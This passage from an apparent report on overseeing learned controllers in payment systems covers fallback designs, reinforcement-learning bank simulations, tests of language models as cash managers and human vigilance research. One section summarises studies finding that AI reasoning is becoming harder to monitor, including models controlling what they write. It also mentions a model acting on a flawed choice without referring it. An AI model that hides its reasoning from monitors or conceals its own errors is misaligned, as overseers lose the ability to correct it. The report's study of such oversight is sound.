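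Suppose the fallback is the fixed two-minute gap and the limit is that no payments remain in the queue at closing time. Under the fixed gap, the queue shrinks by £100 million a minute, so a queue of up to £6 billion can be cleared in the last hour. If the monitor checks every five minutes and the queue can grow by £200 million a minute, the queue could be £1 billion larger at the next check, when only £5.5 billion could still be cleared. An hour before closing, the monitor must therefore switch to the fixed gap if the queue exceeds £4.5 billion. No person has to detect the fault or authorise the switch, so two of the four parts of the response time fall to almost zero.

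The design fails if the estimate of the recoverable states is wrong. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies this estimate as the main constraint on safe switching, and *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes monitors that predict the next state from an assumed model of the system. An aircraft model can be based on physics, but a model of a payment system also has to include how banks behave when they are worried. If banks begin to hold back payments and the queue shrinks by only £50 million a minute, at most £3 billion can be cleared in the last hour before closing, so a switch at £4.5 billion comes too late.

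An operator can rely less on advance proof by checking the fallback while it runs. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, proved that such checks can replace verifying the fallback beforehand. In one of their case studies, neural networks kept groups of simulated F-16 aircraft from colliding, although the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. Runtime checks would let a payment operator use a fallback too complicated to verify in advance, but the operator would still need a way to predict what banks do next.

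The fallback must also be independent of the controller it replaces. Sha requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller, that the simple controller always runs on time, and that it works correctly under every fault the designers have allowed for. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that duplicated learned components can share the same design faults, so a copy does not provide this independence. A second learned controller trained on the same two years of records would also misinterpret the lull. A fixed gap would avoid this error because it does not depend on data.

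Someone also has to decide when to switch back to the learned controller. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the fallback stays in control permanently in the traditional design, and that few researchers had studied the return. Their version retrains the learned controller after a failure and then lets it resume. In a payment system, that would mean introducing new software rules during the working day, a few minutes after the old ones had failed. Waiting until the next morning does little harm, since the system ran on the fixed gap before it had a controller.

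The same checker can guard against mistakes by staff. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the unverified main controller may be a neural network or a human pilot. Sha gives the example of a pain-relief pump that must stay safe whatever button the patient presses. A checker placed after the override would stop a duty officer from setting a gap of 80 minutes instead of 8. It would also stop a correct override in conditions its designers had not foreseen, so the operator has to decide in advance whether a person may overrule the checker.

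## Simulations of learned controllers in payment systems

The formulas in the previous section treat a fault as a steady drift and leave out banks' own decisions. Agent-based models include those decisions by simulating each bank as a separate program with its own rule, and researchers observe what happens when the programs pay one another. If the programs learn their rules by trial and error, the simulation also gives an operator a first idea of how learned software behaves. Few such simulations exist, and nearly all of them model banks' decisions rather than the operator's.

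### Two banks that learn how much liquidity to provide

The most detailed experiment comes from Canada. Castro, Desai and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating Policy Functions in Payments Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained two programs, A and B, to choose how much liquidity a bank should provide at the start of the day. Each program tries to minimise its own cost:

$$\text{cost} = 0.1\,\ell_0 + 0.2\sum_t D_t + 0.4\,b$$

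Here $\ell_0$ is the liquidity the bank provides in the morning against collateral, $D_t$ is the value of payments still waiting after period $t$, and $b$ is the amount the bank has to borrow from the central bank in the evening to settle the rest. The three prices are assumptions, and the price of delay is the least certain because it depends on banks' contracts with their customers, which researchers and central banks cannot see.

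The simplest version has a known answer. The day has two periods, and a bank can spend incoming money only in the period after it arrives. Amounts are measured as fractions of the collateral a bank has available. B owes A 0.15 in the first period and 0.05 in the second, while A owes B 0.15 in the second. B receives nothing before it has to pay, so its best choice is to provide the full 0.2, which costs it 0.02, compared with 0.11 if it provides nothing. A should provide nothing, because B's first payment arrives in time to fund A's payment. Across 50 separate training exercises, the programs' average choices moved to these two values, although neither program had any information that the other existed.

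A's choice of zero is right only while B pays on time. If B's computers failed, A would have to borrow 0.15 in the evening at a cost of 0.06, four times the morning cost of the same liquidity. A program trained only on days when B paid would have no examples from which to learn to prepare for this.

The harder version divides the day into twelve hourly periods and uses payments between two real Canadian banks, whose names the researchers may not reveal. The data cover 380 business days from January 2018 to August 2019, with 90% used for training and the rest for testing. Each program chooses how much collateral to provide from 21 amounts, ranging from none to all of it. The learning method, REINFORCE, gradually raises the probability of choosing amounts that led to low costs. Both programs began by providing about half their collateral and learned to provide less, especially A. Their costs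 stopped falling after about 60 training rounds of ten simulated days each. That is about 600 days of trial and error, or more than two years of business days, and no bank would run that experiment with real payments.

Neither program settled on a single amount. Castro and colleagues think the likely reason is that each was learning while the other kept changing, which made incoming payments hard to predict. They had no formula for the best choice in this version, so they calculated the cost of all 441 pairs of choices on each of the 380 days and took the cheapest pair for each day. This benchmark is demanding because it assumes that the banks cooperate and choose with hindsight. It also becomes impractical as banks are added. With ten banks, there would be about 17 trillion combinations a day, so the operator of a real system could not use this method to check whether learned choices were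 good.

The paper's conclusion that both programs learned to minimise their costs is therefore too strong for the twelve-period version, where the evidence shows only that they learned to reduce them. Before each program chose, the training set-up also gave it the full list of its own payments for the day, which a cash manager does not have. Aldasoro and Desai describe the journal version, published in 2025, as still a simplified setting with two agents.

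### What the reward leaves out

The cost formula contains nothing about other banks. When Castro and colleagues made delay cheaper than liquidity, program A learned to provide less liquidity and wait for B's money. At a delay price of 0.05, for example, holding back a payment for an hour costs half as much as funding it. This behaviour leads to gridlock if every bank adopts it, even though the program would be working as its designers intended. An operator could not see the cause, which is one number inside the bank's software.

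Operators can respond with rules about timing, such as the CHAPS targets for how much banks must pay by noon. An earlier agent-based model, *A competitive multi-agent model of interbank payment systems* (2007), tested one such rule on simulated banks that learn from experience. When the cost of delay was low enough, the rule led banks to hold more liquidity to keep delays down. The model also simulated disruptions and found that, except where delay costs were very low or very high, banks would have provided more liquidity had they known about the disruption. This is a reason for operators to tell all participants about a bank's failure as soon as they learn of it, even before deciding what else to do.

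Knowing the reward and the data is not enough to predict a learned rule. In the liquidity problem, Castro and colleagues got different final rules when they changed the technical settings of the training. With the highest learning rate they tried, both programs quickly settled on an expensive choice and stopped exploring. Two banks could train the same software on the same records and end up with different behaviour, so an overseer would have to test each finished program.

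REINFORCE is a policy gradient method that, in its standard form, learns from interruptions. If a cash manager often stepped in while the program was still learning, the interventions would shape the rule it learned.

*Reinforcement Learning Policy Recommendation for Interbank Network Stability* (2022) simulates a decision closer to an operator's, though in a market for loans between banks rather than a payment system. A learned rule adjusts a number that governs how banks choose their lenders, trading off the supply of money against the interest rate. The designers rewarded the rule for banks' profits because they reasoned that banks would otherwise ignore its recommendation. A payment operator can impose a setting, so it would not need that compromise, but it would have to specify its own objective, and there is no agreed way to value an avoided gridlock.

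### A language model as cash manager

Aldasoro and Desai gave the language model o3 short descriptions of a cash manager's situation and asked what it would do. The model had no training in payments, and the first two descriptions contained no prices for delay. They asked each question ten times, each in a new session.

| Situation | Usual answer | Runs with that answer |
|---|---|---|
| $10 available, two $1 payments waiting, an urgent $10 payment possible in the next period | Delay both | 10 of 10 |
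| $10 available, payments of $1 and $2 waiting, a 90% chance of receiving $2 now, a 50% chance of an urgent $10 payment next | Send $1, hold $2 | 9 of 10 |
| Choose the day's liquidity at a cost of 1.5%, with $5 to pay first, probably an urgent $10 next, and $5 very likely to arrive in each period | Provide $5 | 8 of 10 |

These counts measure consistency, not correctness. When the researchers lowered the chance of an urgent payment in the first situation, the model still delayed both small payments in all ten runs at 0.5%, in nine at 0.25%, and in seven at 0.1%. Waiting delays $2 for certain, while sending delays $10 with probability $p$, the chance of the urgent payment. Waiting is worthwhile only if a dollar of urgent delay costs more than $0.2/p$ times as much as a dollar of ordinary delay. That threshold is 20 times at a 1% chance and rises to 200 times at 0.1%, which would be hard to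 defend for most payments.

The second answer fails a simple check. Any payment leaves less than $10 for the urgent one unless money comes in, so the choices are as follows:

| Choice in the first period | Balance if the $2 arrives | Balance if it does not | Chance of missing the urgent payment | Value delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send nothing | $12 | $10 | 0% | $3 |
| Send $1 | $11 | $9 | 5% | $2 |
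| Send $2 | $10 | $8 | 5% | $1 |
| Send both | $9 | $7 | 50% | $0 |

Sending $1 carries the same risk as sending $2 and settles less. Its one advantage is that the bank would be short by $1 instead of $2 if things went wrong. Even if the bank could borrow the missing amount, sending $1 would never be the single best choice. The bank should send nothing when a dollar of shortage costs more than 20 times as much as a dollar of delay, and $2 when it costs less than that.

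The model's answer also included holding the $2 payment until it was clear whether the money had arrived. If the payment were released once the money arrived, the bank would have $9 whether or not the money came, and would miss any urgent payment. Holding both payments and releasing the $2 one only after the money arrives would always leave at least $10. Aldasoro and Desai call the answer "not fully optimal". In the one run that departed from it, the model delayed both payments, which removed the risk.

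The third answer makes sense on one reading of the question. If the bank can spend incoming money in the same period, providing $5 costs about 8 cents on average and providing $10 costs 15 cents. If it has to wait until the next period, as in the Canadian simulation, the urgent payment will usually be late, and providing $5 costs about 21 cents. This assumes that a bank cannot send half a payment. A human cash manager would know which rule applied or ask.

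OpenAI had removed o3 from the menu of its web service by the time the paper came out in November 2025. The researchers repeated key questions with its successor, GPT-5, and got consistent results. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5, so the run counts describe software that a bank would no longer choose. The counts may understate what current models can do. Replacement also complicates supervision, because the supplier of a rented language model can change the bank's decision rule. The bank would need to repeat its tests with every new version.

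### The same answer at many banks

Delaying payments may be a sensible precaution for one bank but harmful if every bank does it. Suppose ten banks have $10 each, and each owes $1 to two others and is owed $1 by two others. Every bank also faces a possible urgent payment of $10. If all of them send their small payments, each receives $2 and still has $10. If all of them follow the model's first answer and delay, $20 of payments wait and no bank is better prepared for the urgent payment. The model gave that answer in every run, so banks that all used it would be likely to delay at the same time. A liquidity-saving mechanism would settle these payments, but only if the banks put them in the queue.

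Aldasoro and Desai list synchronised behaviour among the risks, but they say that their agent considered only its own costs, and they did not simulate several agents together. In theoretical work, Jain and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning*, explain that language-model agents can herd because they learn from earlier decisions as well as from outside information. In a payment system, one bank's program might slow down because others did, even though its own information gave it no reason to. This differs from the example of the ten banks, which never observe one another and wait only because they share a model. Limiting what each program can see would reduce copying but would not address the shared model.

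The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, launched *Project Logos* (2026) in June with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project will compare language-model agents that manage simulated portfolios with agents that follow written rules, and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less alike. The project's poster also lists planned tests of the agents under stress and of ways to change their behaviour. BIS has promised a proof-of-concept report but has not posted results on the project's page. Even good results would need to be applied to payment systems with care, because a bank that delays a payment directly deprives another bank of money, whereas an investor who waits does not usually stop others from trading.

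### Referring odd payments to people

Aldasoro and Desai also tested whether the software could carry out a task by itself. They wrote an online form with multiple-choice questions about cash management and let ChatGPT's agent mode, running on GPT-5, open and complete it. The last questions described unusual instructions, such as several transfers of $50 million from a client who normally sends between $1 million and $5 million. The agent could process, defer, verify or flag the payments. It completed the form without help and tended to ask for human intervention when a payment looked like a fault or fraud.

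An operator would want this behaviour, but the test was easy because the anomaly was ten times the client's usual maximum and the form offered caution as one of the answers. The paper does not report how often the agent referred such cases, or how often it referred ordinary ones. Referral helps only if the agent rarely refers ordinary payments. If it referred 1% of 10,000 ordinary payments a day, staff would receive 100 false alarms daily and would soon stop reading them closely.

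The test also covers only problems that originate outside the agent. An agent that refers strange payments may still fail to refer its own mistakes. In the second situation above, the model sent $1 without asking anyone.

### Whether written reasoning can warn an operator

The Canadian programs return a number without an explanation. A language model can also produce a chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. A supervisor could read this text, or have other software read it, and step in before a bad decision takes effect. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend such monitoring alongside other safety methods. They also warn that some misbehaviour goes unnoticed and that the method may stop working as developers change how they build models.

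A reader can use simple arithmetic to find errors in the reasoning that Aldasoro and Desai printed. In the second situation, the reasoning puts the balance below the $10 cap after the model sends $1 and receives $2, but the balance would be $11. In the third, it gives 0.00045 as the probability of having to borrow after both incoming payments fail. From the odds in the question, the probability that both fail and the urgent payment arrives is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.00009. A single missing payment is enough to leave the bank short, and the probability of at least one failure together with an urgent payment is about 1.8%, some 200 times higher. The researchers printed brief summaries rather than the full text, so some of these errors may have come from the summaries, and an operator would probably see a summary too.

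The errors did not reliably indicate which decisions were poor. The choice of $5 was reasonable despite the wrong probability, while the weak choice in the second situation had a fluent explanation about preserving liquidity. Someone who checked only whether the explanations sounded sensible would have approved both choices.

Most research on monitoring asks whether a model's text reveals what the model is doing, and the outlook for this kind of monitoring has worsened. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it works as intended. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists financial services among the settings where monitorability matters most. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several properties that make monitoring possible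 are weakening. The technical report behind that assessment, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

Researchers at OpenAI expect the same trend. Their *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how well models solve problems without writing anything down and how far they can control what they write, both imperfect measures of monitorability. Better base models did more without written reasoning, and reinforcement learning could increase models' control over what they wrote. A bank that used reinforcement learning to adapt a language model to payments might therefore make the model's explanations less reliable, though nobody has tested this.

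The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes extra training that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its output. This training improved monitorability both in three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor and in models they had not altered. However, reasoning that matches the output can still contain a mistake, so it could accurately show why a model sent $1 even if that was the wrong amount.

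Written reasoning is therefore more useful to an operator for diagnosis than for detection. Staff might learn from it that the software had mistaken a bank failure for a lull, which could save several of the 10 minutes that diagnosis takes in the hypothetical case. The alarm should come from balances and payments, which the settlement system records regardless of what the model writes. Staff also could not read all of the reasoning, since 1,000 decisions a day at 100 words each would produce 100,000 words.

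### A controller with a readable rule

Some controllers need no written explanation because staff can read the rule itself. Hammerl (2026), in *Optimal Control of Reserve Asset Portfolios for Stablecoins*, designed one for the issuer of a stablecoin, a digital token that the issuer promises to exchange for one dollar. The issuer earns interest on short-term government bills but needs cash when many holders want their money back. Every eight hours, the controller decides how much to move between the two. If $s$ is the average gain, in dollars, from moving one dollar, the amount moved per hour is

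$$m = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |s| \le 0.0001 \\[4pt] \dfrac{|s|-0.0001}{8\times 10^{-13}} & \text{otherwise, up to \$125 million} \end{cases}$$

A gain of 0.01 cents or less does not cover the cost of trading, so the controller moves no money. At 0.015 cents, it moves $62.5 million an hour, or $500 million before the next decision. At 0.02 cents or more, it moves the maximum, $1 billion in eight hours. Staff can check any of these figures with a calculator and can see in advance that a larger expected outflow will never make the controller hold less cash.

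Strictly speaking, this rule is calculated rather than learned, but part of it is harder to interpret than the formula suggests, because the value of $s$ comes from a forecast of withdrawals and an optimisation over future costs. If the forecast is wrong, staff will see a correct calculation from a bad input, much as they would with the misread lull.

Hammerl simulated 92 days under three kinds of stress, with 100 runs. The controller never lost the peg to the dollar, while a strategy that always maximised interest lost it in every run of two scenarios. However, Hammerl counted a run as a failure only if the token's price fell by at least 85 cents, so a fall to 50 cents would not have counted. Zero failures in 100 runs is also consistent with a real failure rate of up to about 3%, and Hammerl acknowledges that so few runs cannot measure small probabilities well. The controller's task was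 also easier than it would be in a real crisis, because the simulated withdrawals followed the same type of process that it uses for its forecasts.

After a sudden shock, the controller took 2.77 days on average to speed up its purchases of cash. Part of that delay comes from the threshold it uses to ignore false alarms, which worked in the third scenario. A stablecoin issuer with enough cash may be able to wait that long, but a payment system has to finish its work the same day. A similar rule for matching runs would therefore need a forecast that updates within minutes, and its threshold would have to filter out false alarms with less data.

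### Simulations without a supervisor

None of these simulations included a person who watched the software and could correct it. Castro and colleagues let their programs choose without interruption. Aldasoro and Desai mostly tested the model as an assistant, but no cash manager received its advice. It is unknown how many managers would have noticed that sending $2 was no riskier than sending $1, or how long they would have taken.

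This would not be hard to measure on a small scale. Researchers could show working cash managers the model's answers, some good and some bad, with and without the written reasoning, and record which answers the managers overruled. The reasoning might help them find errors or persuade them to accept bad advice.

Testing the operator's side would take more work, starting with the simulator with many AI agents that Aldasoro and Desai want. To test oversight, it would also need a learned controller for a core setting such as the gap between matching runs, a bank failure that the controller was not trained on, and real staff with the power to override it. The Canadian simulation is much simpler, with two banks, payments that can be split, and no market in which banks borrow from each other. No staff took part in any of these simulations, so they cannot supply the response times that the theory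 requires. The best available evidence on response times comes from people who supervise other kinds of automation.

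## Experiments on people who watch and override automated systems

During the Second World War, psychologists began to measure how well people watch machines, after British airborne radar observers had missed German submarines. The observers were well trained and had strong reasons to stay alert, but the longer they watched, the more signals they missed. Researchers have since tested many people who monitor automatic systems or can override their decisions. These studies come from laboratories, cockpits, factories and shops rather than payment systems, but they can improve on some of the guesses in the invented case, especially the 10 minutes allowed for diagnosis.

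### How attention falls during a watch

Norman Mackworth turned the radar observers' job into a laboratory test in 1948. Participants watched a clock hand move in equal steps and pressed a button whenever it jumped two steps at once. The double jumps came about 12 times per half-hour and a shift usually lasted two hours, according to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock*. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Academies chapter on tank crews, reports that detection fell by about 10% in the first 30 minutes and more slowly after that. Across later studies, at least half of the eventual decline in detection came within the first 15 minutes.

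The size of the loss varies. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, presents results from three laboratories where signals came about 30 times an hour. Detection fell from about 85% to 75% in one, and from around 70% to just over 50% in the other two.

People who miss more signals have not necessarily become worse at recognising them. They may have become more reluctant to report them. Signal detection theory separates these two changes by comparing the share of real signals that a person reports (the hit rate) with the share of harmless events that the person reports by mistake (the false-alarm rate):

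$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, and $d'$ measures how well the person can tell signals from harmless events. Suppose a duty officer reports 80% of real faults and 5% of harmless readings early in a shift, but only 70% and 2.5% two hours later. In both cases $d'$ is about 2.5, so the officer distinguishes faults from harmless readings as well as before but now wants stronger evidence before reporting a fault.

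Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about which change causes the decline. The review also considers a simpler explanation, that people stop looking for a while. The cause matters to an operator because an officer who is reluctant to report doubtful cases needs encouragement, while one who has stopped looking needs an interruption. In Mackworth's experiments, a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to concentrate had no effect. In a 1958 experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline.

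A double jump in the clock test is over in a moment, but a failed bank's outgoing payments stay at zero until the bank recovers, so an officer who looked away can still see the problem later. On the other hand, people detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer, and the theory assumed one real fault a year among hundreds of false alarms. The officer may also not know what the next fault will look like, whereas Mackworth's participants knew what to look for.

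The number of things people watch has no consistent effect on how well they detect signals. In one experiment, people who watched three displays at once missed signals from the start. In others, with 6 to 36 sources, detection hardly declined over several hours, although people still missed many signals. An operator therefore can't assume that a busier screen will keep staff alert. An audible alarm is safer, because people sustain their performance better when listening for signals than when looking for them. The Bank of England's plan to use automatic monitoring to call out staff during the early session of CHAPS fits this evidence, provided that the monitoring covers the right figures.

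### Why reliable software is harder to supervise

Staff also watch less closely when the software rarely fails. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had participants fly a simulated aircraft while an automatic routine monitored its systems and sometimes missed a malfunction. Participants overlooked more of these failures when the routine's reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

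A learned controller that has worked well for two years resembles the constant routine, and duty staff normally have other work. An operator could assign one person only to watch the controller, but that person would face the same kind of uneventful watch that wore down Mackworth's participants. Short turns with regular interruptions would probably work better than either arrangement, though nobody has tested this in a payment system.

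Even people who notice a failure may be slow to deal with it. Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes recommendations from stored knowledge, and then let the program fail. They measured participants' situation awareness, their understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. When awareness was low, participants took longer to make decisions after the failure. Endsley and Kiris concluded that awareness was low most likely because participants had gone from working on a problem to watching a program work on it. Participants who kept more control over the task lost less awareness.

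*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) tested different ways to divide a simulated control task between a person and a computer. Automating the execution of decisions helped most while the system worked, but it made recovery worse after the automation failed. On Aldasoro and Desai's scale for bank software, this is roughly the step from Level 2 (the software recommends) to Level 3 (it acts). A bank that takes this step gains speed in normal operation but should expect its staff to need more time when the software fails.

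### The hardest cases, with the least practice

Writing about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that this problem is hard to fix through design because designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. The operator then takes over only when something has gone wrong, which is when the work requires more skill than usual. But the operator has had little practice, because the software does the work the rest of the time.

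Bainbridge argued from earlier studies of people who controlled industrial processes by hand. Experienced operators moved a process to a new level with few actions, and it settled quickly. Inexperienced operators made it swing above and below the target, the same kind of swing that the delay equation describes. Someone who was once skilled but has only watched for years may perform like a beginner. Bainbridge did not measure how fast skills fade, so the paper can't be used to work out how often staff need to practise.

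It reports that staff who ran plants by hand sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A person who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time and must act on minimal information.

If diagnosis in the invented case took 15 to 30 minutes instead of 10, even the faster response, with a good alarm and authority given in advance, would take 20 to 35 minutes, and the other banks can wait only 25. The comparison is rough, because running a chemical plant by hand requires more detailed knowledge than finding out why a queue has grown. It still suggests that 10 minutes is optimistic for staff who have been doing something else, and more so for senior staff called out at night.

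Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and inexpensive, and notes that it isn't possible for an aircraft in flight. Payment operators have an advantage over pilots because switching off the learned controller and returning to a fixed two-minute gap meets both conditions. Staff could therefore do it as soon as the alarm sounds and look for the cause afterwards. With 3 minutes for detection and 2 for action, they would correct the gap after 5 minutes. They would still need a diagnosis before asking the other banks to stop paying Bank L, because naming the wrong bank would do serious damage.

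Bainbridge points out that a company installs a computer because it can weigh more factors, faster, than a person can. The person overseeing it therefore can't check each decision in real time and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. With a learned controller, that person would watch queues and balances rather than judge whether 240 seconds was the right gap.

Acceptable results can also hide a growing fault. An automatic controller may keep compensating until it can adjust no further, so that people see the trend only when it is beyond control. Suppose one bank's payments gradually slow over a morning, and the controller shortens the gap between matching runs to keep the total flow steady. The total looks normal until the gap reaches its one-minute minimum. Staff would have a warning if their screen also showed how far the controller had moved from its usual setting.

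Bainbridge suggests that staff work by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. Staff at a payment operator could, for example, choose the gap themselves for half an hour on a quiet afternoon. A simulator could include rare events such as a bank failure, but not faults that its designers have not thought of, so the training has to teach general ways to investigate. The cost is likely to look excessive because staff need the most training when their software hardly ever fails.

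### Whether trained staff do better

The loss of attention seen in students watching a laboratory clock also affects professionals. The research started with professional radar observers, and later researchers found the same loss of attention in industrial process control, semi-automated train driving and the detection of computer intrusions. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, found complacency in both beginners and experts and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

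The review also covers automation bias, the tendency to rely on a decision aid instead of checking for oneself. It leads people to miss problems the aid does not report and to follow incorrect advice. Training and instructions did not prevent it, and it affected teams as well as individuals. Requiring two people to approve each change to a payment system therefore gives less protection than it appears to if both rely on the same screen.

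Accidents are harder to interpret than experiments. MITRE (2021), an American research organisation, repeats an account in which the 1992 crash of an Air Inter Airbus A320 near Strasbourg illustrates pilots' excessive confidence in automation. However, French investigators considered it likely that the crew had chosen the wrong descent mode, which would make the crash an example of confusion about a setting. Because its cause is disputed, this single accident adds little to the experimental evidence.

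Some kinds of training do help. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment in which participants practised a detection task several hundred times until it became automatic, and their performance then stayed stable throughout the watch. Other studies found that people who had trained with frequent signals did better later, even when signals became rare. People can, it seems, be trained to recognise a familiar pattern, but it is much harder to train them to resist the effect of years of reliable software. An operator could therefore drill staff on a simulator in which banks fail several times an hour. Staging faults in the live system would be a mistake because, as Bainbridge warns, people stop trusting a system that fails too often.

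### Readiness to use software that people can change

People who can override software may also refuse to rely on it at all. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed in 2015 that people often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if its mistakes are smaller than a person's. They called this algorithm aversion. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), they tested whether people would accept an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust it.

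Participants predicted how well American high school students had done in a mathematics test, using nine facts about each student. They could base their predictions on a statistical model that was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average, and they earned more for accurate predictions. In the first experiment, with 288 people, 32% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, and 76% chose it when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

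The second experiment, with 816 people recruited online, varied the limit on adjustments. Even a small amount of control made people more likely to choose the model. Of the participants who could not change it, 47% chose it, compared with 71% of those who could adjust it by up to 10 or 5 percentiles and 68% of those who could adjust it by only 2.

The third experiment tested whether this lasted after its 818 participants had seen their own results. They made ten forecasts, learned how far off they had been, and chose a method for ten more.

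| Method chosen for the second ten forecasts | Average error (percentiles) |
|---|---|
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 percentiles | 17.9 |
| Model alone | 18.2 |
| Model, adjusted without limit | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts alone | 24.5 |

Participants chose among these methods, so differences between the people in each group may explain part of the gaps. But the researchers randomly assigned who could adjust with a limit and who could adjust freely, and the groups offered the limited version made smaller errors. Limited adjustment was not reliably better than leaving the model alone, but it helped by keeping people from rejecting the model altogether.

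A payment operator should be careful with this result. Staff who can change the gap by only 30 seconds might gladly accept the controller, and the small override would make them feel in control, but they could not bring an eight-minute gap back to two. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that large adjustments may improve accuracy when people have important information that the algorithm lacks. An operator could set narrow limits on ordinary adjustments but always let staff return to the fixed gap.

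Aversion to algorithms is not universal. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people often gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Experienced professionals relied on the algorithm less than the public did, which made them less accurate. The participants had not seen the algorithm fail before they received its advice, which may explain much of the difference from the 2015 result. A duty officer will probably trust a new controller too much until it makes a visible mistake, and too little after that.

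*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports an experiment that supports part of this account. Participants set prices in repeated simulated markets and could hand the decision to an algorithm. Between 45% and 86% did so, depending on the version and stage of the experiment. More people used the algorithm when they could override its suggestions than when they had to accept its prices, as Dietvorst and colleagues would have predicted. But use fell as participants gained experience, even when they could override it.

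The same experiment is relevant to the risk that many banks will use the same software. The pricing algorithms kept prices high when they dealt only with one another, but this pattern did not persist once people could choose whether to use them. Human choice may similarly break up synchronised behaviour among banks' cash-management programs, although people often copy one another in a crisis too. This remains a guess, because a limited search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 on finance staff who supervise AI decisions.

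### Which changes to forecasts helped

Companies have much longer records of people overriding software than laboratories do. Many firms use a program to forecast demand for each product, and planners then revise the forecasts. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies with actual sales. On average, the planners' changes improved accuracy in three of the companies. Large changes tended to help, small ones often reduced accuracy, and upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones.

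An earlier version, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), gives more detail about three manufacturers and a retailer. It counts a change as in the right direction if demand turned out higher than the program's forecast after an upward change, or lower after a downward one. It counts a change as small if it was below the median size for its direction.

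| Planner's change | Right direction at the manufacturers | Right direction at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Small, upward | 55% | 36% |
| Large, upward | 74% | 61% |
| Small, downward | 63% | 77% |
| Large, downward | 79% | 82% |

When the retailer's planners raised a forecast slightly, they chose the right direction less than half the time. Many upward changes were also too large, even when the direction was right. Across all the retailer's upward changes, the median error rose from 21% to 43%.

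Fildes and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to optimism, since planners tend to believe that a promotion will succeed. They assume that planners make large changes when they have reliable information and small ones when they are unsure. The records do not show what each planner knew, so the size of a change is only a rough indicator of how reliable the planner's information was. An operator who ordered staff to make bigger changes would not be giving them better information.

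Planners were better at finding bad forecasts than at replacing them. At the manufacturers, the program's median error was about 14% for forecasts that planners left alone and about 20% for those they changed. Their changes cut the error only to about 18% when they raised a forecast and 16% when they lowered one. They also missed some of the program's worst mistakes, which were large enough to give the untouched forecasts the highest average error of all.

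If duty staff have the same strengths, an operator should treat their suspicion as a reason to switch to the fixed gap, rather than ask them to calculate a better one. Without that rule, an officer in the invented case who sensed trouble at 11:05 might reduce the gap from four minutes to three and wait to see what happened.

More recent evidence suggests that planners' inside knowledge is less valuable. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of the products. Large downward changes again did well, but there was little sign that planners made good use of relevant information the program lacked, and they seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead. A statistical correction for their usual biases improved the adjusted forecasts, but an operator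 would need to record many overrides before applying a similar one.

### A field experiment on overrides

Records of past overrides can't show for certain what would have happened without them. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, avoided this problem by running an experiment at an American car parts retailer. The retailer's software identified slow-selling parts that stores should stop stocking, and its buyers could overrule it, which they did more than half the time. For 12 months, the retailer followed the buyers' decisions in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random. The experiment covered more than 30,000 products, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021).

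Stores that followed the buyers made 5.77% less profit. But for parts that were new to the market, the buyers' overrides raised profit by more than 23%. The software had no sales history for these parts, while the buyers could learn about early demand from manufacturers, who supply the dealers that do warranty repairs. Most of the parts were older, so the losses on those outweighed the gains on new ones.

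The misread lull resembles a new product because the controller's records contain no long failure at a large bank. The duty officer has the advantage of a telephone call from Bank L. Part of this advantage would disappear if designers gave the controller each bank's payments and balance instead of system-wide totals, but only the officer would still hear that a data centre had flooded and that repairs would take until three o'clock.

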